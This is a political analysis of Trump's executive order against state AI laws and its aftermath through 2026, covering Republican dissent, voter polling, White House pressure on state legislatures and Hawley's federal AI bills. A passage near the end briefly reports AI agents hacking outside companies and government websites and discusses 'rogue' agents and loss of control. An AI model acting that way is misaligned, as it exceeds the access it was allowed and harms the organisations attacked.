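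Hawley's claim about jobs was more of a forecast. He could point to employers' predictions, but not yet to a measurable national effect. The Washington Post's November story cited a Yale study that had found no discernible evidence that AI was disrupting the labor market. The story also said that the heads of Walmart and Amazon had told their workers to expect AI to change or eliminate their jobs.

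The order threatens laws that protect workers more explicitly than it threatens laws that protect children. Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order singles out, covers hiring. News From The States reported that the legislature had postponed the act until June 2026 and that its Democratic sponsors meant to carry on despite the order.

California is vulnerable to a challenge for a similar reason. Its Civil Rights Council had clarified that the state's employment discrimination rules apply to AI and prohibited systems with an "adverse impact" on protected groups, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Like Colorado's act, these rules cover hiring systems based on their effects, an approach the administration objects to. A Texas law that forbids only intentional AI discrimination is a less likely target.

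The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' interests, expects the order to do harm beyond its effect on these laws. It points out that the order never defines artificial intelligence, so the administration might also target rules on the automated tools that employers have used for decades to manage staff. It also worries that states will avoid passing laws against AI-assisted wage theft and discrimination.

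None of this has much to do with Hawley's argument about workers. Colorado's act can help an applicant whom a hiring system unfairly rejects, but it does not stop a company from replacing its staff with software. The order has no provision on electricity rates, and the recommendation to Congress makes an exception for data center infrastructure. His argument about workers is a poor reason to object to this order, though it is a good reason to want the federal laws he was proposing, such as a requirement that companies disclose AI-related layoffs.

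The administration answered concerns about workers by pointing to economic growth. Trump wrote in November that AI investment was helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that state overregulation threatened to undermine it. The White House later promised to spare consumer protection laws, but that promise apparently does not cover Colorado's act, even though The Regulatory Review says the act's purpose is to protect consumers.

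### The other Republican dissenters

DeSantis objected on legal grounds, posting on 8 December that an "executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress could in theory do so. He was right, but his objection applies more to Trump's promise of "One Rulebook" than to the lawsuits and grant conditions in the order Trump signed. DeSantis also complained that Congress had wanted to block the states without proposing a coherent scheme of its own, which was close to Hawley's view.

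Senator Mike Rounds, who had criticized the "hodgepodge" of state rules in the summer, had similar doubts about presidential power. In November he said about a possible order that he was "not sure what they can do" beyond urging Congress to get to work. In December he told Everett that states were acting because Congress was slow.

Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, objected that the country had already let social media companies "destroy our children's mental health" and should not repeat the mistake. Sanders wrote, "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities."

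Of the dissenters, these two came closest to Hawley's argument about children, but Cox was willing to accept a different kind of order. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* describes two alternative drafts that conservatives sent to the White House that week. One would have made "human flourishing" the main aim of AI policy and set up a working group of federal and state officials. The other would have opposed only "woke state AI laws". On the day of the signing, Cox said he preferred an alternative that did not bar state laws. Trump's final order reflected neither draft, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*.

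Greene objected on the grounds of states' rights, writing in a post quoted by LexisNexis (2025) that "States must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI." Taken literally, this would rule out even a good federal law that displaced state ones, so it goes further than anything DeSantis or Cox said. AlterNet's article on the order also quotes her warning, "If you kill federalism, I'm out," but she was talking about her vote on a bill that let AI "run wild for the next 10 years".

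Several House Republicans made milder versions of the same point to NOTUS in the week after the signing. Clay Higgins of Louisiana called the states an appropriate "petri dish" for AI policy. Mike Kennedy of Utah thought states could show the federal government what good regulation looks like, and Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a "blanket moratorium". In these comments, they defended state laws in general and did not attack Trump or his order.

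Bannon cared most about Trump's voters. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published three days before the signing, he said that ordinary Americans detested the "broligarchs", his word for the technology billionaires around Trump. He also said that these men would desert the president once the midterm campaign turned ugly. In a December memo to Republican leaders in Congress, the party strategist Chapin Fay made the same case more politely, warning against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry".

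### Who softened after the signing

Blackburn's change was the most striking, because she had done more than anyone to defeat the summer moratorium. The day after the signing, she posted, "President Trump is right: we need federal standards," and offered to help him draft them. She soon released her own large bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

She could fairly claim to be consistent, since in July she had wanted federal protections for children before Congress blocked state AI laws, and the order called for a federal law. But her post did not mention the lawsuits or the grant conditions, which could pressure states before Congress passed any protections.

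Sanders had softened her opposition before Trump signed the order. When Axios asked about the coming order, her spokesman said she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration. The statement mentioned protecting Americans but did not repeat her demand to drop preemption.

DeSantis and Cox went ahead with their own plans for AI. Bannon became harsher, calling the order "entirely unenforceable" and an embarrassment after "two humiliating face plants" in Congress. Even he blamed Sacks, telling Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president.

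The loudest Republican critics of the order were mostly outside Congress. The order could directly hurt governors who had AI laws to defend, while senators could avoid a quarrel with Trump by talking about the federal law that everyone said they wanted. Blackburn did this, and Hawley largely did too.

### What Trump's voters thought

Bannon's warning about voters can be partly tested. The most direct evidence is the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, a YouGov survey of 1,000 voters in November 2025. The institute, a conservative think tank that campaigns against preemption, asked them what they thought of Congress using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence".

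Among Trump voters, 43 percent opposed preemption, 25 percent favored it and 32 percent were unsure. Among all voters, 57 percent opposed it and 19 percent favored it. The institute advertised "majorities across parties" against preemption, but by its own figures only a plurality of Trump voters opposed it.

The question's wording probably raised the opposition somewhat. Some people may dislike slipping any unrelated measure into a military bill, and the question did not mention a national standard that might replace the state laws. The poll was also taken before the order, so it did not measure what Trump voters thought of the order.

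Toscano and Stone, who both work for the institute, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for their January 2026 report. They showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's line about the working man, compared with 60 percent for a statement by Pope Leo XIV and 35 percent for one by Sacks on cutting red tape. This suggests that Hawley's language about workers appeals to many voters, though the line was not about state laws.

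They also ran an experiment in which they told each person that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held a particular position, such as limiting state AI regulation, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to support that candidate. Republican-leaning voters nationally were close to neutral about candidates who favored preemption. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, Republican candidates who favored it lost support among voters of both parties, but Republican voters in Democratic states were more likely to support them.

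This gives Bannon's argument some support in the states where Republicans are strongest, and gives senators from those states a reason to resist preemption. But Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching their votes "with a grain of salt". Donalds, whose state was one of the six they studied most closely, told NOTUS he did not expect voters to punish Republicans over the issue.

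## The order in practice and Hawley's own bills, 2026

A year after Trump signed the order, there is no sign that any state has lost federal money because of it or that a court has struck down a state AI law at the administration's request. The order had more effect on state legislators. Several Republicans dropped or weakened AI bills after hearing from the White House, and in Missouri the order itself helped stall a bill. Hawley spent the year promoting federal AI laws but did not make clear whether they should replace state laws.

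### Lawsuits, the list and the money

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued a state over an AI law, but it has supported Elon Musk's company xAI in two cases against state laws.

The first case concerned Colorado's AI Act. xAI sued on 9 April to stop the act from taking effect on 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Later that month, the federal government asked to join the case and filed its own complaint. The Justice Department argued that the act violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, and because it exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Andreessen Horowitz's staff had developed a different argument, about interstate commerce.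 The equal protection argument works only against laws on discrimination, so it would not help the government against a chatbot law for minors.

Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's AI act against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it temporarily, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. The state then repealed the act, which probably leaves the court little to decide. The administration still made the Colorado law the main example in a July proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

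The second case bears more directly on Hawley's concerns, because he had named deepfake pornography as one of the things states must be free to fight. In August the Justice Department supported xAI in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, a document in which the government gives its opinion on a lawsuit between other parties. The filing weakens the assurance that the administration would leave protective state laws alone.

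It is unclear whether the AI Litigation Task Force handled either case. Axios asked whether the Colorado suit was part of the work the order required, but the department did not immediately answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In November, the department set up a separate AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and works with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

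It is also unclear whether Commerce published its evaluation of state laws, which was due on 11 March. Without it, states cannot know which laws could cost them BEAD money.

In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no indication that the White House had enforced the order by going to court against a state's AI law or by withholding money. The report overlooked the Colorado case, in which the government had joined a private company's suit two months earlier. No later report of a withheld grant has appeared.

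### Missouri and other Republican states

Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri, introduced a bill that would make the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. The bill would also ban harmful deepfake videos and prevent AI from having the legal status of a person. *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (Mitchell, 2026) relies mainly on Nicola's account.

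When Nicola brought the bill to the floor, two fellow Republicans stalled it by citing the order. They said they worried the federal government would withhold almost $90 million in BEAD money, which rural Missourians depended on for internet access. Nicola replied that Texas and other states had passed AI protections without losing anything.

Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, to defend the bill. Nicola said Meyer told him that the bill was too broad, some penalties were "a bit steep", and its limits on developers would hold back innovation. Nicola disagreed, but he began an eleventh version that was softer on developers. He was also promised a call with the White House's AI policy staff, but it had not happened a week later. He said he would rather have Congress write the rules, but felt he had to act because it had not.

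Mitchell's headline suggests more federal pressure than Nicola describes. Nicola made the call himself, and he does not say that Meyer threatened the money. The two state senators inferred that threat from the order. They may also have misjudged the risk to the money, because the order's condition covers only non-deployment BEAD money in states with a law on Commerce's list. Missouri had not passed the bill, and there may have been no list. The order could therefore slow a bill even without being enforced, much as Bullock had predicted for Republican states.

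Mitchell's article includes no comment from Hawley on the dispute in his own state. It quotes an unnamed person who worked on a similar bill in Tennessee and was surprised that the White House would intervene in the home states of Hawley and Blackburn when it needed both senators for a national law. This person said the intervention had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation".

The pressure was more direct in Tennessee. State senator Ken Yager told colleagues on 7 April that the White House had called that morning about his bill on child safety and AI transparency. He offered an amendment removing parts of the bill "at the suggestion of the White House".

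The Utah bill, which would have made companies publish safety and child-protection plans, failed. A supporter blamed a White House memo sent mid-session, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. In Florida, DeSantis's AI bill of rights passed the state Senate, but the House speaker, whom the White House had contacted in February, refused to take it up. He said he agreed with the White House about state AI laws, so the contact may not have changed the outcome.

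Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March to object to the pressure on Utah and other states. These disputes were all over bills, although the order told officials to identify existing laws.

Legislators elsewhere kept pursuing AI laws. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy group, told the Associated Press. Illinois lawmakers almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to plan against catastrophes and have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own policies. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". A growing number of states, some led by Republicans, also restricted how chatbots may interact with children.

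State lawmakers were also writing narrower bills after governors vetoed or otherwise stopped broad ones. That change began before the order, so the order cannot be the only cause.

### The GUARD Act and the layoffs bill

Hawley's main alternative was for Congress to pass the protections that states were trying to pass. He told Axios in March that "the first thing we need to do" was to stop chatbots from targeting children.

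Besides banning AI companions for minors, the GUARD Act as introduced would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Companies would have to check their users' ages, so adults would have to prove their age too, which is the main drawback of this approach for anyone who values privacy. Hawley (2026) explains in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that the bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm.

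The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April and sent it to the full Senate. By June, Hawley was complaining of pressure not to hold a floor vote, which he took as evidence of the technology companies' power. There is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, Hawley will have to reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control.

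The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley introduced with the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner in November 2025, is more modest. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, but it would not prevent any layoffs. Employers would judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, so the figures might be unreliable. Still, Hawley's argument about workers has relied heavily on forecasts, and the bill addresses that weakness by collecting data on actual layoffs.

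Hawley does not say in his op-ed whether either bill would leave stricter state laws in place. If Congress does not address this, a state could usually keep a tougher chatbot law or ask employers for more detail about layoffs. Congress could change this by adding an express preemption clause to either bill before passing it.

### The June speech and op-ed

On 2 June, Trump signed a separate order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models before release. Later that day, Hawley spoke in Washington at a gala for American Compass, a populist conservative think tank with close ties to Vice President JD Vance. He told an audience of about 500, including administration officials, that Republicans should act against AI's potential to disrupt the labor market.

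The Dispatch observed that Hawley was "careful not to criticize the president" and read the speech as an implicit criticism of Vance's position on AI and his relationships with Silicon Valley investors. Vance is a possible rival for the 2028 nomination, so Hawley had reasons to draw that contrast, but he did not say he was doing so.

That month he also said Republicans could be "the party of the donor class and the share price" or the party of workers and families (Benson and Atterbury, *GOP faces internal divide over AI policy as Hawley leads populist revolt*).

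The op-ed, which appeared in The Free Press a week after the speech, mentions neither Trump nor the order. It opens in Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000 people. Hundreds of residents went to a council meeting there to ask how a $6 billion data center would affect their energy bills, land values and water. The council approved the project, and a few weeks later voters removed every member who was up for reelection.

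Hawley then made three demands. He wrote that government should find out what AI is doing to jobs and help workers adapt, because a universal basic income would pay people without giving them the dignity of work. He also wanted the law to require data center companies to supply their own power and protect local water, and to force companies to make chatbots safe for children. He supported the last demand with the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Raine's parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them how he felt.

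Hawley wrote that behind all of these disputes was the question of "who gets to set the rules", and that citizens should set them instead of technology companies. He did not discuss whether citizens should do so through their states or through Congress, which was the question the order had raised. Nicola's bill would have been an obvious Missouri example.

### Testing, liability and data centers

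In the second half of the year, Hawley focused more on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hacked into outside companies and government websites. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, responded with a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill would set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These include catastrophes that safety researchers fear, such as loss of control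 over a system or its use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labor market, which covers Hawley's worries about workers.

In mid-September, Hawley's bill was one of three AI safety bills with no timetable for a vote, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

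At the end of the month, Hawley announced another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or people who use AI agents to commit crimes. He defended the bill on 30 September at a hearing he chaired on "rogue" AI. He said AI agents are "a product", so their makers should be responsible if a recklessly designed one shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room.

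The idea resembles Nicola's, since both would hold people liable for what their AI systems do. One witness, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, thought courts could already do this under state tort law. He also urged Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability, which would hold developers liable without proof of recklessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that the other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to Trump and emphasized competition with China.

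The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", while Hawley wanted commitments that courts could enforce. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarizes a Politico report that Hawley's position drew praise from Democrats and could give him a role in writing legislation in 2027.

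Hawley also proposed restrictions on data centers. In February he and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so that they do not raise other customers' bills. In March he said only that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause data center construction "gets at" local concerns. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterms, he urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority, and himself called for a national pause on construction.

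The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026) that Hawley had identified a real problem but chosen "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan would make developers pay the extra costs they create, which is close to what the GRID Act was meant to do. A national pause would also overrule communities that want a data center, which is awkward for Hawley because he had defended local experiments.

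### Preemption proposals, March to December

Even Republicans who wanted some federal preemption could not agree on how much. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked, "Where is the level?" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Hawley told the same publication, "There needs to be legislation on this," without saying how it should affect state laws.

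In March the White House published its four-page framework for Congress, which asked for a law that would preempt state AI laws at odds with the administration's approach while protecting children, intellectual property and free speech. Hawley said there was "a lot to work with", particularly on children's safety online. This was his clearest comment on any of the year's preemption plans, but he was praising the part he already agreed with and did not say whether he accepted the rest. The person who worked on the Tennessee bill told Mitchell in April that Hawley and Blackburn were "pretty far off" from the weaker standards under discussion in the House, which suggests he wanted stronger ones.

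On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override a California law that makes developers summarize their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Federal rules would replace the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce the new rules.

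Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal duties to replace the state laws it removed. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The exception for laws on how AI is used would probably save many state rules on chatbots and children, but safety groups thought the preemption would reach further in practice. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Hawley has no known position on the draft, and his op-ed five days later did not mention it.

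In September, Reuters reported on a Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Nobody had published the text, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, so it was impossible to know which state laws the draft would override.

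In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included the Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media asked the Senate to set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it. Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", the coalition wrote. The negotiators had more immediate problems, including a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Hawley pressed for his own bills that month but is not known to have said whether he would support the Senate draft or its preemption of state laws.

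By early December, the main proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's change is especially clear because she had co-written the June draft.

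The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, an idea similar to Hawley's liability bill. Hawley is not known to have taken a public position on any of the three proposals. None has become law, so states can still enforce their AI laws, subject to the lawsuits and grant conditions that the order allows.
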